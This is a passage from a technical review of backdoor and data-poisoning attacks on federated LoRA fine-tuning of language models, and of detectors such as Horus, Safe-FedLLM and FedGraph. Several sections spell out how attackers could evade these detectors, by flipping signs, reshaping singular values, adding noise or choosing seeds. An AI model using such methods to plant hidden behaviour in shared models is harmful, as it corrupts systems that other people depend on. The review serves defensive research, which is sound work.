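| LLaMA-13B | 0.39% | 3.66% | 5.18% | 2.20% |
| LLaMA-33B | 3.13% | 5.13% | 4.33% | 0.33% |
| ChatGLM | 0.32% | 5.60% | 6.93% | 1.68% |
| GPT-2 | 0.00% | 0.67% | 0.13% | 0.07% |

Poisoned answers rose in every model, most clearly in ChatGLM and LLaMA-7B. The rates are shares of all test answers, so they aren't comparable to the attack success rates of a backdoor with a trigger. The clean LLaMA-33B model also had 3.13% of its answers classified as poisoned, which suggests that the classification produces a fair number of false alarms.

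The fall in unusable answers is harder to interpret. In ChatGLM, unusable and harmful answers together made up 7.25% of answers before the attack and 7.28% after it. In LLaMA-33B, their combined share fell by two percentage points. The attack may have turned answers that would have been unusable into harmful ones, or the classification may not reliably separate the two.

To test stealth, Dong and colleagues ran three detectors on the uploaded matrices. Norm thresholding flags a matrix that lies too far from the average, FoolsGold flags clients whose updates are suspiciously similar over time, and spectral signatures flag outliers along the main directions in which the updates vary.

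| Detector | Malicious updates caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Norm thresholding | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FoolsGold | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Spectral signatures | 0.0% | 13.65% |

FoolsGold and spectral signatures flagged honest clients more often than malicious ones. In two-dimensional plots of ChatGLM's matrices at round 30, the malicious clients lay among the honest ones in early, middle and late layers.

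The norm result is less informative than it looks, because the attack is designed to keep its matrices within a set distance of the average. The threshold was also loose, at 2.5 standard deviations. If the server computes the standard deviation over all ten clients, two attackers who are equally far from the average inflate it, so neither can be more than about 2.2 standard deviations away, no matter what they send. The attack also sets its limits by how far honest clients' matrices move, which a real client would have to guess because it receives only the averages.

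The finished models were easier to tell apart than the matrices. Perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model, rose from 14.9 to 30.4 in LLaMA-7B and from 21.3 to 70.1 in ChatGLM. ChatGLM's grammar errors also rose from 3.9 to 13.3 per answer. An operator who occasionally sampled a few answers would have had a reasonable chance of noticing the change.

### Whether the attack needs separate averaging

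None of these experiments shows that separate averaging caused the attack to succeed. Dong and colleagues did not run the same attack against an exact average, so we don't know how well it would have worked there. They also did not run a detector on the products, although they recommend doing so and call it composition monitoring. They warn that it would sacrifice some of LoRA's efficiency, but a server can compare low-rank products without forming the full matrices.

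Gradient Assembly Poisoning reached its target on LLaMA-13B in 42 rounds, while ordinary data poisoning took 82. On ChatGLM, the two attacks took 33 and 75 rounds. The server used separate averaging in both cases, so the comparison shows the advantage of editing the matrices directly but does not measure the effect of the server's method.

The attack's stated objective also fits the argument poorly. It moves the average A towards the harmful adapter's A and the average B towards the harmful adapter's B, as two separate goals. The paper's explanation mentions the product of A and B, but the formula for the objective does not include it. An attack designed to exploit separate averaging would choose A and B together, so that the harm came from their combination. This attack pulls each matrix towards a harmful target slowly enough to avoid detection. Exact averaging would not obviously prevent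 that either, because the terms that are linear in the changes are the same under both methods. The attack's gain from cross terms could be small or large, and measuring it would require the missing experiment.

Some of the reported numbers are also inconsistent. In the introduction, the attack lowers LLaMA-13B's BLEU score (a measure of word overlap with a reference answer) from 0.83 to 0.71, but in the results table the score rises from 0.77 to 0.83. The 0.71 and the two other scores quoted in the same sentence of the introduction belong to LLaMA-7B under attack. The abstract reports a BLEU loss of up to 14.5%, which matches the fall from 0.83 to 0.71, so it seems to come from the same mix-up. The largest loss in the table is 25%, for ChatGLM, whose score falls from 0.76 to 0.57. The introduction also reports a 63.1% increase in ChatGLM's answers of six to ten words, but in the table they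 fall from 4.6% to 2.6%.

Even allowing for these errors, poisoned answers rise in all five models, but the errors make it unwise to rely on any single figure. The experiments are decent evidence that clients can poison a FedIT-style system while passing weak tests on each matrix. The claim that testing or averaging the products would have stopped them rests on argument rather than experiment.

### Aligning the factors first

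Several methods try to reduce the mismatch while keeping the convenience of averaging small matrices. In FedRot-LoRA, each client rotates its factors after local training and before sending them. The client finds the rotation that brings its A closest to the previous round's average A, and applies the opposite rotation to B so that the product stays the same. In the next round it aligns B instead, and it continues to alternate between the two. The best rotation has a closed-form solution that requires decomposing only an r by r matrix. Because the shared average can be a poor guide early in training, clients usually rotate only part of the way.

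Among honest clients, the method narrows the gap between the separate and exact averages but does not close it. With three clients, the gap was between 9 and 27 times smaller than under FedIT, depending on the task. With 50 clients, average accuracy over five language tasks was 87.3%, compared with 76.8% for FedIT. *FedPA-LoRA* (Jeon, Her and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap on MNLI with three clients and found it smaller with FedRot-LoRA than with FedIT, and smaller still with FlexLoRA, which averages the products.

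The problem with FedRot-LoRA as a defence is that the clients do the rotating. A malicious client can skip the rotation or choose one that makes matters worse, and the server does not check. The server has each client's factors and the previous average, so it could calculate the rotations itself, but that would not stop the rescaling trick. Rotation preserves lengths, so a B that is a hundred times too long stays that way. Zhang and colleagues also tried having clients rescale their factors to match the average. This made no difference to accuracy, with 86.5% on MNLI compared with FedIT's 86.6%, and they kept to rotations. Honest clients evidently have little need to correct their scale, but an attacker would change it deliberately.

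Chen, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Beyond Factor Aggregation*, make the whole repair on the server. They distinguish the mismatch from a fault they consider more basic, which is that the server's result can change when a client rewrites the same product with different factors. Their method, GLoRA, extracts from each B the set of output directions it can reach, which is the same however the product is factored. The server combines these sets into a shared one, expresses every client's product in it, and averages there. The result equals the exact average if the shared set is large enough to hold all the clients' directions, and otherwise equals the part of the exact average that fits. They prove that no invertible R chosen by a client can change the result, so all four rows of the table above would give the same answer.

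Qiao and colleagues prove that rotating the factors beforehand doesn't change the result for any server that averages products. Their own method therefore alters the products by replacing each client's input directions with the server's reference directions. It then weights each client by its number of examples multiplied by a score for how well its original directions fit the reference. The score depends only on A, so a malicious client can keep it high by leaving A near the reference and putting the malicious change in B.

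Both methods aim to improve accuracy rather than security, and neither prevents the simplest attack. A client that multiplies its actual product by ten still contributes ten times as much to GLoRA's average. Invariance to the choice of factors, which stacking also provides, prevents an attacker from using the factors to disguise that multiplication, but the server still has to check for it.

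## The case that the adapter matrices give attackers away

The detectors that missed Gradient Assembly Poisoning were general-purpose methods that predate federated LoRA. Newer detectors use the adapter's structure. An adapter is small enough that a server can decompose every client's matrices, run a classifier on them, or compare every pair of clients in each round. Its two matrices also learn differently, so malicious training might show up more clearly in one than in the other.

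Three detectors use clients' adapter matrices to look for attackers. Horus examines A, Safe-FedLLM examines B, and FedGraph measures how closely clients' whole adapters agree. All three need each client's own matrices, which secure aggregation would hide.

### Horus: the singular values of A

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity-Oblivious Robust Federated Learning*, designed Horus for clients that differ in their data and type of neural network. These clients' adapter matrices have different sizes, so the server can't compare them entry by entry. Horus instead compares the singular values of each client's A matrix. At rank r, every A has r singular values, σ_1 to σ_r, whatever its size, and they measure how much A scales inputs along r perpendicular directions.

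The server first calculates the spectral entropy H, which is high when A responds about equally in every direction and low when one direction dominates:

s_i = σ_i / (σ_1 + … + σ_r)

H = −(s_1 log s_1 + … + s_r log s_r)

It then calculates the top-k energy ratio, the share of the total that belongs to the k largest singular values:

R_k = (σ_1 + … + σ_k) / (σ_1 + … + σ_r)

The experiments used rank 8 and k = 5. If all eight singular values are equal, H is about 2.08 and R_5 is 0.625. If only one is nonzero, H is 0 and R_5 is 1. An attack that scatters small changes over many directions raises H and lowers R_5, and an attack that concentrates its changes does the opposite. Horus therefore scores each client by its distance from the round's averages, whichever way it deviates:

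score = λ × |(1 − R_5) − average of (1 − R_5)| + (1 − λ) × |H − average of H| / (standard deviation of H)

The server drops clients whose score exceeds a set percentile, such as the 95th. It averages the remaining clients' A and B matrices separately, giving more weight to clients whose main direction matches that of the previous round's shared adapter.

Zhang and colleagues chose A after watching clients under attack. In one example, R_5 for A stayed above 90% in the network's final layer, and two poisoned clients always had a lower ratio than an honest one. The ratio for B fluctuated much more and at times did not separate honest from poisoned clients. The team concluded that a detector based on B would raise too many false alarms.

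The experiments tested Horus on three sets of small images with ten clients, some using convolutional networks and others recurrent ones. From round 20 of 200, two clients carried out one of six attacks, either flipping labels or editing their uploads. Horus had higher accuracy than eight other defences, including Krum and the median, in 49 of the 54 combinations of dataset, attack and data split. The margins were usually small, averaging 2.73 points over the best alternative on CIFAR-10.

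Replacing A with B in the score made a much larger difference. These are the results on CIFAR-10 under the Fang attack, which edits updates to get past robust aggregation rules:

| Matrices used for detection | Accuracy of the global model |
|---|---|
| A only | 48.37% |
| B only | 37.60% |
| A and B | 39.77% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to B's instability, which they believe led the server to exclude too many honest clients. But a percentile cut-off excludes about the same number of clients whatever the score measures. With ten clients, the 95th percentile normally falls between the two highest scores, so the server drops exactly one client per round, even if two are malicious or none is. If the experiments used that setting, using B can only have led the server to drop the wrong client, not more clients. Even with a perfect score, the server would have kept one of the two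 attackers. The weighting step must therefore have contributed to the defence, and accuracy fell to 45.43% without it.

The experiments measured the accuracy of the finished models, not how many attackers Horus caught, and they did not include backdoor attacks. The best value of λ was 0.7 for attacks that made concentrated changes and 0.3 for those that made scattered ones, and a server would not know in advance which to expect.

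### Safe-FedLLM: the changes in B

In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) worked with language models and reached the opposite conclusion about which matrix to use. Their malicious clients train normally, but on harmful requests paired with harmful answers. These clients use no trigger and aim to make the shared model unsafe in general. The honest clients train on ordinary chatbot conversations.

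The detector, or probe, is a logistic regression. The server takes the change in B since the start of the round for every adapter in the model's first transformer layer, joins these numbers into one long list x, and divides x by its length. It then calculates

probability that the client is malicious = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a · x + c)))

Dividing by the length discards the size of the change, so the probe uses only its direction. The weights a and the constant c come from a simulation run before federated training starts. In the simulation, half the clients are malicious and every update has a label.

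Safe-FedLLM can apply the probe in three ways. The step-level defence classifies a client's update after each of its ten local training steps and weights the client by its share of benign verdicts, with older verdicts counting for gradually less. The client-level defence scores only the finished update and averages the scores over the rounds in which the client has taken part. The shadow-level defence has each client train a second adapter that never enters the shared model, and applies the probe to that adapter instead. If a share ρ of the second adapter's steps look malicious, the defence multiplies the client's weight by (1 − ρ)^7, so three suspicious steps out of ten reduce the weight to 8% of its original value.

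In the experiments, the server picked three of ten clients in each of 100 rounds, and the adapters had rank 8. Tao and colleagues reported safety scores instead of attack success rates. The scores below come from a pattern-matching check of the models' answers to harmful requests, with higher numbers being safer. Three of the ten clients were malicious, except in the first row, and the detection rates are for Llama-3.1-8B:

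| Defence | Malicious updates caught | Honest updates flagged | Safety score, Llama-3.1-8B | Safety score, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attackers, plain averaging | – | – | 90.8 | 97.7 |
| Plain averaging | – | – | 51.7 | 60.8 |
| Multi-Krum | – | – | 60.2 | 72.9 |
| DnC (removes spectral outliers) | – | – | 60.0 | 80.6 |
| Step level | 98.0% | 4.8% | 88.9 | 70.4 |
| Client level | 100% | 7.5% | 84.4 | 69.0 |
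| Shadow level | 100% | 0% | 91.9 | 97.9 |

On Llama, all three versions restored most of the lost safety. On Qwen, the step-level and client-level versions did worse than DnC, which needs no labelled examples of attacks. They did better than DnC on the other three dataset pairs.

The shadow-level defence has the best results but relies on the attacker's cooperation. Each client trains its own shadow adapter, so a malicious client could train the shadow adapter on clean data and the real one on harmful data. The step-level defence has a similar weakness, because the server must trust each client's report of its intermediate steps. Only the client-level defence examines the update that enters the average.

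The client-level rates appear to cover only the first 20 rounds of training. They fit a total of 60 updates, at three clients per round, and the 7.5% would then be three honest updates out of 40. Precision at both the step and client levels fell in later rounds, as the shared model moved away from the one the probe was trained on. Tao and colleagues deal with this by freezing each client's weight after round 20, but an attacker could then train honestly for 20 rounds and keep a high weight for the other 80.

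A classifier also needs examples of the attack. The probe was trained on different entries from the same datasets as the clients' data, so the experiments did not test an unfamiliar attack. Honest and malicious data always came from different datasets, so the probe may partly have learned to tell those datasets apart. If so, an honest company fine-tuning a content filter on harmful text might look malicious. The probe also transfers poorly to other base models and requires the clients' adapters to start from the same random values as those in the simulated run.

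### Why Horus uses A and Safe-FedLLM uses B

Both papers agree that B varies more than A across clients, but they disagree about whether that variation hides an attack or reveals it. *CF-LoRA* (2026) also found that B varies more among honest clients. It gave 12 clients the same starting adapter, trained each for four epochs, and measured the cosine distance between every pair of A matrices and every pair of B matrices. The A matrices stayed fairly similar, while the B matrices moved further apart as the clients' data became more different.

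The matrices differ partly because B starts at zero, which leaves A with almost no gradient until B has grown. *Stochastic Projections and Rank-Aware Learning Rates for Federated LoRA* (Malekmohammadi, Smith and colleagues, 2026) shows that the change in B during that time is roughly the full weight matrix's gradient, compressed by A. Safe-FedLLM therefore needs a shared starting adapter, because two clients with identical gradients but different A matrices would produce different changes in B.

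*CF-LoRA* interprets the similarity of the A matrices as a sign that they capture general information. Malekmohammadi and colleagues argue that A acts mostly as a random projection and stores little knowledge. The distances in *CF-LoRA* can't show which interpretation is right, because they are measured between whole matrices, and A matrices with the same random start look alike whatever the clients learn. B starts at zero, so any distance between two B matrices comes entirely from training.

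If A barely moves, a client that only poisons its training data will leave little trace in it. That supports Safe-FedLLM's choice, but it doesn't explain Horus's results, because its A matrices had clearly moved. A random A with many columns has nearly equal singular values, so at rank 8 its R_5 would be not far above 0.625. Horus measured more than 0.9. Its clients had trained for ten epochs before federated training began, so B was no longer zero and A was receiving substantial gradients. The same score would detect nothing in a design that freezes A.

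The attacks also differed. Five of the six in the Horus experiments edited the uploaded numbers, which can disturb A as directly as B, whereas Safe-FedLLM's malicious clients changed their matrices only through training.

The disagreement, though, most likely arises because Safe-FedLLM trains its detector on labelled examples and Horus doesn't. Suppose honest B matrices vary widely in one direction, and malicious training adds a small but consistent shift in another. A detector that looks for outliers will mostly flag honest clients with unusual data, while a classifier trained on labelled examples can ignore the first direction and use only the second. B may therefore contain more information about an attack than A and still be the worse choice for a server that has no labelled examples of attacks. No experiment has tested both matrices with both kinds of detector on the same clients.

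Research on accidental errors supports the same conclusion. *Decoupled Low-Rank Adaptation for Robust Federated Fine-Tuning*, presented at ICML 2026, found that when some training labels are wrong, one part of the adapter tends to learn stable, general information while another is more likely to absorb the wrong labels. If the part that absorbs errors is mostly B, label-flipping attacks should show up in B, but so should the mistakes of careless honest clients, and a server that excluded clients on that basis would penalise them along with the attackers.

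### FedGraph: agreement between clients

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *FedGraph*, use the whole adapter rather than choosing one matrix. They argue that honest clients pull the model in different directions because their data differ, while attackers who share a backdoor all pull it the same way. They therefore consider clients suspicious if they agree too much.

FedGraph subtracts the shared adapter from each client's and calculates the cosine similarity of the resulting updates for every pair of clients. It links two clients if their similarity exceeds 0.8. Each client then gets three numbers that describe its place in this network:

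- degree, the number of clients it has links to
- betweenness, how often it lies on the shortest path between two others
- closeness, how near it is to all the others along the links

The clustering algorithm HDBSCAN groups clients whose three numbers are similar. A cluster must contain more than half the clients, and the server gives every client outside it a weight of zero.

Chen and colleagues tested FedGraph on three language models of about 7 billion parameters, with rank-32 adapters and ten clients that all took part in every round. Four of the clients were malicious, and they poisoned half their data and multiplied their updates by 1.2. The table gives the attack success rate when the trigger is present, for four of the attacks on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. FLAME is an earlier defence that combines clustering, clipping and noise.

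| Backdoor and goal | Plain averaging | FLAME | FedGraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, insulting replies | 70.7% | 77.0% | 0% |
| CTBA, insulting replies | 92.0% | 83.8% | 0% |
| Sleeper, answering harmful requests | 57.0% | 55.0% | 21.0% |
| BadNets, wrong sentiment label | 73.2% | 79.0% | 45.9% |

The last row overstates the trigger's effect, because with FedGraph the model gave the attacker's label to 34% of inputs even without it. Still, the abstract's claim that FedGraph consistently reduces ASR to below 10% is not true for every attack.

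The abstract also reports 95.5% detection accuracy, meaning the share of malicious updates that FedGraph caught, and a 2.33% false positive rate. Both figures are averages over five backdoors, for one model (LLaMA) and one attack goal (insulting replies). In the same test, FLAME caught 15.9% of malicious updates and flagged 49.5% of honest ones, so it excluded honest clients about three times as often as attackers.

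The quality of the resulting models is harder to judge. Perplexity was about 256,000 with plain averaging and 353 with FedGraph, but even 353 is very high for a working language model. FedGraph's models also had a BLEU score of 0.013, which means their output had almost no word overlap with the reference answers.

Excessive agreement is only part of what FedGraph detects, as two example client networks from Chen and colleagues show. In one, the four attackers are all linked to each other and the six honest clients have no links, as the theory predicts. In the other, the six honest clients are also all linked to each other and form a separate group. The attackers stand out in that case because FedGraph treats the larger group as honest. The method therefore depends on an honest majority at least as much as on honest clients being diverse.

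### Disguising the matrices

An attacker who knows about these detectors can most easily evade Horus's score by leaving A alone and putting the harmful change in B, since the score uses only A. The weighting step does use B, but only its main direction, without the sign. A client could therefore train honestly and then upload −B instead of B. Its score and weight would not change, but the product of its matrices would be the reverse of what it had learned.

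Many pairs of A and B have the same product, so a malicious client can change A's entropy without changing BA. Suppose a rank 2 adapter's A has singular values 9 and 1, which gives an entropy of 0.33. The client can stretch the weaker direction by a factor of nine and shrink the matching direction of B by the same factor. A's singular values are then both 9, and its entropy is 0.69. More generally, the client can replace A with RA and B with BR⁻¹, choosing the invertible matrix R to give A any set of nonzero singular values, including the honest clients' average. Rotations and uniform rescaling don't affect Horus's score, so the client has to stretch some directions more than others to change it.

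Safe-FedLLM's probe depends on the direction of the change in B but not its size. In the first round, when the shared B is zero, a client can flip the signs of both A and B. Their product stays the same, but every number the probe receives changes sign, which will usually turn a high probability of malice into a low one.

How much such a disguise weakens the attack depends on how the server combines the adapters. With stacking or another exact method, only the product of the two matrices affects the shared model, so the attacker loses nothing. With separate averaging, the client's B mostly multiplies the other clients' A matrices, so a client that flips both signs would push the shared model away from its harmful target. Stretching A to fool Horus also shrinks part of B, which reduces that part of the client's influence. Separate averaging therefore has an advantage over exact methods when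 a detector examines the factors, although it also lets clients enlarge their influence by rescaling. This follows from the algebra, and none of the three papers tested it. This kind of disguise would not work against a check on the product under any method.

Attackers can get around FedGraph's similarity threshold by adding random noise to their updates. If several attackers have identical updates and each adds its own noise, half as long as the update, the similarity between them falls from 1 to about 0.8, because random noise in so many dimensions is almost perpendicular to the update and to the other attackers' noise. Slightly more noise takes the similarity below the threshold and removes the links between them. The attackers would then look just like the honest clients if those have no links either, but would still stand out if the honest clients are linked. Chen and colleagues considered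 attackers who use fewer clients or less poison, but not ones who add noise.

### A single attacker, or a little poison everywhere

When Chen and colleagues reduced the number of malicious clients to one, FedGraph caught only 30% to 40% of the attacker's updates and flagged 8% to 14% of honest ones. A lone attacker has no accomplices whose updates agree with its own. If the honest clients have no links, the attacker has none either, so FedGraph can't tell them apart.

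Most lone attackers also achieved little. Without any defence, three of the five backdoors had an ASR of zero and BadNets reached 13%, but CTBA reached 37%. FedGraph reduced CTBA's ASR to 1% despite catching only 40% of the malicious updates, so a detector that misses most of an attack can sometimes still stop it. But when three attackers used the Sleeper backdoor, FedGraph caught 17% of their updates and did not lower the ASR, which was 34%, compared with 31% under plain averaging.

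The poison can also enter through honest clients. In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) considered an attacker who plants poisoned examples in public or crowdsourced data, which honest clients then use unknowingly. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on question answering, with ten clients and rank 4 adapters. When 10% of the training data was poisoned and spread over all the clients, ASR was between 93% and nearly 100%. With 2% poisoned, it was above 70%.

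Concentrating the poison in fewer clients made the attack weaker. With the poisoned share held at 10%, ASR was below 1% when one client in ten had poisoned data and above 60% when four did. In Zhao and colleagues' explanation, each affected client's update contains a small push towards the backdoor. These pushes all point the same way, so they survive averaging, while differences between the clients' ordinary updates partly cancel.

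Krum kept ASR near zero as long as fewer than half the clients had poisoned data, and so did FreqFed, which clusters clients by the low-frequency part of their updates. Both failed above half. Zhao and colleagues did not test the three LoRA detectors, but FedGraph and Horus would face the same problem, because both compare each client with the rest of the group. If every client has some poisoned data, the group's average also contains the backdoor, so no client stands out.

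The signal also faded in the experiments after a quick rise, because the poisoned examples produce almost no gradient once the model has learned the backdoor. Updates from affected clients then look much like clean ones, so a detector has to catch the attack early.

Safe-FedLLM's probe scores each client separately, so it does not need a majority of clients to be honest. But the malicious clients in its training examples used only harmful data. If only 2% of a client's data were poisoned, almost all of its update would come from legitimate training. The probe would need a much lower threshold to detect that client, and would then also flag more clients with no poisoned data.

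## Whether freezing one matrix closes the gap

A client that uploads both matrices can rescale one against the other, flip both signs or reshape A's singular values, all without changing its product. FFA-LoRA takes this freedom away, because all clients share one fixed random A and send only B. Sun and colleagues, who designed it to make private training more accurate, point out that it makes separate averaging exact:

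mean(B_i) × A = mean(B_iA)

With only one A there are no mismatched pairs, so the cross terms disappear.

In the earlier example with ten clients, one client gained outsized influence by sending b = 10 and a = 0.1, whose product is only 1. If a is fixed at 1 for every client, sending b = 10 gives a product of 10, and a check on b will find it. The same holds for full matrices if the rows of A are independent, because only one B then gives any particular product, and a client can't change B while keeping the product the same. The server must use its own copy of A and ignore any that a client uploads.

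### What distances between B matrices measure

Norm clipping and Krum both depend on distances. With a shared A, the distance between two clients' products is

‖B_iA − B_jA‖² = trace of (B_i − B_j) AAᵀ (B_i − B_j)ᵀ

If the rows of A are perpendicular and have length 1, AAᵀ is the identity matrix and the right-hand side is ‖B_i − B_j‖². A server that clips the B matrices, runs Krum on them, or takes their geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates) then gets the same result as if it had used the full products. The coordinate-wise median is an exception, because taking the median of each entry of B and then multiplying by A generally doesn't give the median of each entry of the products.

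A random A approximately preserves the relative distances between clients' B matrices. With 4,096 inputs and rank 16, multiplying by A stretches every difference between B matrices by 60 to 68 times the standard deviation of A's entries. If one client is twice as far from the average as another in B, it is between 1.8 and 2.3 times as far in the product. At rank 256 the stretch varies from 48 to 80 times the standard deviation, so relative distances are preserved less closely.

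Layers of different widths can also distort the comparison. If A's entries have the same variance in every layer, a layer with four times as many inputs changes the model twice as much for the same B. Standard LoRA software avoids this by reducing the variance in wider layers. A server can remove the remaining error by multiplying each B by the square root of AAᵀ, which is only an r by r matrix, or by starting with an A whose rows are orthogonal. Sun and colleagues suggest orthogonal starting values as future work, though not for security.

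A defence that measures the real update can still miss a malicious one. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks that is not specific to LoRA, found that the median and trimmed mean failed against attackers who used little poison over several rounds, because their updates differed only subtly from honest ones. Krum handled those attacks but failed when attackers sent greatly enlarged updates in a single round. Krum favours updates that are close to others, and the enlarged updates were close to each other, though far from the honest ones.

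Freezing A may also allow noise to be used as a defence with less loss of accuracy. When clients train both matrices, noise in A and noise in B multiply each other. With A frozen, only B receives noise, and it enters the product linearly. Sun and colleagues tested this with three honest clients who clipped their gradients and added noise to protect their data. At the weakest of three privacy settings, accuracy on the inference task MNLI was 78.8% with FFA-LoRA and 39.5% with ordinary LoRA. To defend against backdoors, the server would have to add the noise itself, since a malicious client can leave it out. These experiments don't show how much noise would be enough.

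### What a malicious client can still add

Client m now contributes B_mA, which changes the layer's output for an input x by B_m(Ax). As with any adapter, this change depends on x only through the r numbers in Ax, but with A frozen, the client can no longer choose how those numbers are computed from x. *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* (2026) proves that however long training lasts, FFA-LoRA's total change to the weights stays within the row space of the original A, so it can never reach a target outside that space. The paper makes this point about honest training, but it also applies to an attacker's target.

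A random rank 16 adapter with 4,096 input dimensions can reproduce only about 0.4% of the squared length of a given weight change. But an attacker doesn't need a particular weight change, only an output that differs between inputs with and without the trigger. The following estimate of how well a random A preserves that difference is derived, not measured.

Let t be the direction that the trigger adds to the layer's input, and let c be a direction found in ordinary inputs. Both have length 1 and they are perpendicular. The attacker wants the layer to add v to its output when t is present and nothing when only c is. One choice is

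B_m = v(At)ᵀ / ‖At‖²

This B gives exactly v for t. For c, it gives v multiplied by (At)·(Ac)/‖At‖², which would be zero if A kept t and c perpendicular. For a random A, this factor averages zero and has a typical size of about 1/√r, or 0.5 at rank 4, 0.25 at rank 16 and 0.125 at rank 64. So at rank 16, an ordinary input of the same strength typically gets a quarter of the attacker's effect, either along v or opposite to it.

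Malekmohammadi and colleagues show that training with a frozen random A is like full fine-tuning with noisy gradients, with a signal-to-noise ratio of r/(d_in + 1). At rank 16 with 4,096 inputs, the noise has about 256 times the squared length of the signal. But the noise is spread over thousands of directions, and its typical size in any one direction is about 1/√r of the signal's length, which agrees with the estimate above.

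The importance of a 0.25 error depends on how strong the trigger is relative to ordinary inputs. If ordinary inputs are ten times as strong along c as the trigger is along t, the unwanted effect is 2.5 times the intended one and the simple attack fails. The attacker can then choose B so that inputs along c have no effect. At rank 16, the attacker can cancel up to 15 ordinary directions this way, as long as the trigger remains distinguishable from them. Some error would remain if ordinary inputs varied strongly in many more directions. At low rank, freezing A should therefore hinder attacks with faint triggers more than attacks with conspicuous ones.

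The attacker has other ways to reduce the error. A language model has adapters in many layers, and if 24 of them push towards the same answer with independent errors, the combined error is about 0.05 instead of 0.25. The attacker also knows A from the start and can search for a trigger that A separates well. Operators may also help the attacker by raising the rank, since freezing A leaves fewer parameters to train. Sun and colleagues argue that the fair comparison is between FFA-LoRA at rank 16 and ordinary LoRA at rank 8, because both train the same number of parameters.

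The restriction doesn't apply to layers that clients train without a frozen A, so an attacker could use such a layer to avoid it altogether. Sun and colleagues also froze the output layer of their classifier, but clients in the image experiments on backdoor lifespan evidently trained the whole output layer.

Evidence from honest training suggests that freezing A often works well enough but sometimes lowers accuracy substantially. *SEQR* (2025) cites theoretical work suggesting that an adapter with a frozen random A should perform about as well as a fully trained one. Malekmohammadi and colleagues compared a permanently frozen A with one redrawn every round, keeping the number of trainable parameters the same. Redrawing A raised average accuracy from 78.8% to 80.3% on language-understanding tasks, and from 61.9% to 76.0% on one question-answering task. Whatever limited honest clients on the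 question-answering task would presumably hinder an attacker too, though a backdoor requires far less learning than a whole task.

### Designs that let A change

Because a permanently frozen A can reduce accuracy, several designs restrict training in other ways. They differ in what they leave to a malicious client:

| Design | What a client can change in one round | What it can affect over many rounds |
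|---|---|---|
| FFA-LoRA | B | Outputs for inputs that the original A can distinguish |
| RoLoRA | Either A or B | Any input and output directions |
| CFLoRA | Part of A and the complementary part of B | Any input and output directions |
| SPRA-LoRA | B, used with a new random A | Any input and output directions |
| FedSA-LoRA | A | Which inputs activate the other clients' own B matrices |

RoLoRA alternates between the two matrices. In one round all clients freeze the same A and train B, and in the next they freeze the new B and train A, so each round's average is exact. *Robust Federated Finetuning of LLMs via Alternating Optimization of LoRA* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for a rank-one linear model with honest clients, this alternation turns A towards the correct input direction exponentially fast, while FFA-LoRA keeps A's initial direction.

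An attacker can use the same mechanism. It first changes A so that one row responds to the trigger, and in the following round changes B to attach the answer it wants. If the other nine of ten equally weighted clients have stopped changing, the product after the two rounds is

BA + 0.1 BΔA_m + 0.1 ΔB_mA + 0.01 ΔB_mΔA_m

The last term has the same small weight as after one round of separate averaging. But the attacker receives the new A before choosing its change to B, and can repeat the process.

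RoLoRA also makes distances harder to interpret. When clients train A, a change to one of its rows affects the model in proportion to the length of the matching column of B. If one column is ten times as long as another, the same change to its row has ten times the effect. Clipping based on A alone would not account for this, so the server, which has B, needs to use it to weight the rows.

*Robust Federated Finetuning of Foundation Models via Alternating Minimization of LoRA* (Chen, Ju and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the RoLoRA paper, uses "robust" to mean that accuracy holds up when adapters are smaller or clients' data differ more, not that the method resists attackers. With 50 honest clients and rank 2, RoLoRA reached 85.2% on MNLI, compared with 62.8% for FFA-LoRA and 59.0% for separate averaging. "Robust" in the 2025 paper's title doesn't refer to attackers either, and that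 paper tests fewer trainable parameters and more clients.

CFLoRA trains some rows of A and some columns of B in each round. The server's mask keeps clients from changing a column of B and the matching row of A together, and Ma and colleagues prove that this makes the average exact. But the mask changes every round. If it assigns each dimension by a fair coin toss at rank 16, about four dimensions will switch from training A to training B from one round to the next, and there is only a 1% chance that none will. An attacker selected in both rounds can therefore nearly always carry out the two steps that work against RoLoRA.

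The server also has to enforce the mask. In the basic version, the server's update rule discards changes to entries that should be frozen. The rule for clients of unequal rank omits this step because honest clients have already applied the mask. A malicious client could send changes to the frozen entries, and a server that followed the formula literally would include them.

SPRA-LoRA, from Malekmohammadi and colleagues, trains only B but draws a new random A each round. The server averages the products, adds the result to the model's weights, and resets B to zero. Within a round, A limits an attacker as it does in FFA-LoRA. Across rounds, the changes accumulate in the weights, and their errors partly cancel because each round's A is different. An attacker who pursues the same target for E rounds has an error of about 1/√(rE), or 0.025 after 100 rounds at rank 16. Redrawing A therefore helps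 a persistent attacker just as it helps honest clients, though it stops the attacker from designing a trigger around one known A.

Security also depends on who draws A. Malekmohammadi and colleagues mention that clients can synchronise A through a common random seed, but don't require it. If clients choose their own seeds, an attacker can try thousands and keep the one that best separates its trigger. Separate seeds would also defeat most comparisons between clients. Two clients with identical gradients but independent A matrices would produce updates with a cosine similarity of about r/d_in, or 0.004 at rank 16 with 4,096 inputs. Under Krum, every client would then appear about equally unrelated to every other, and FedGraph would detect no agreement between accomplices. A seed chosen by the server and shared by all clients of the same rank avoids both problems.

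In FedSA-LoRA, clients train both matrices, so neither is frozen. They share only A and keep their own B, so client i uses B_i multiplied by the average A. *Selective Aggregation for Low-Rank Adaptation in Federated Learning* justifies sharing only A by arguing that A learns general knowledge and B learns what is specific to each client. A malicious client can't send the others a B, so it can't directly dictate an output.

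When clients share only A, an attacker may not need to send a malicious B to plant a backdoor. To make a sentiment classifier label every triggered text "positive", for example, the attacker can try to change A so that triggered texts produce the same r numbers as typical positive texts. Each honest client's own B would then turn those numbers into "positive". The attacker would have to enlarge its change to survive averaging, and nobody has tested whether this works. The server would have trouble detecting the attack because it never receives any client's B and so can't compute any client's product BA.

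### Detection from B alone

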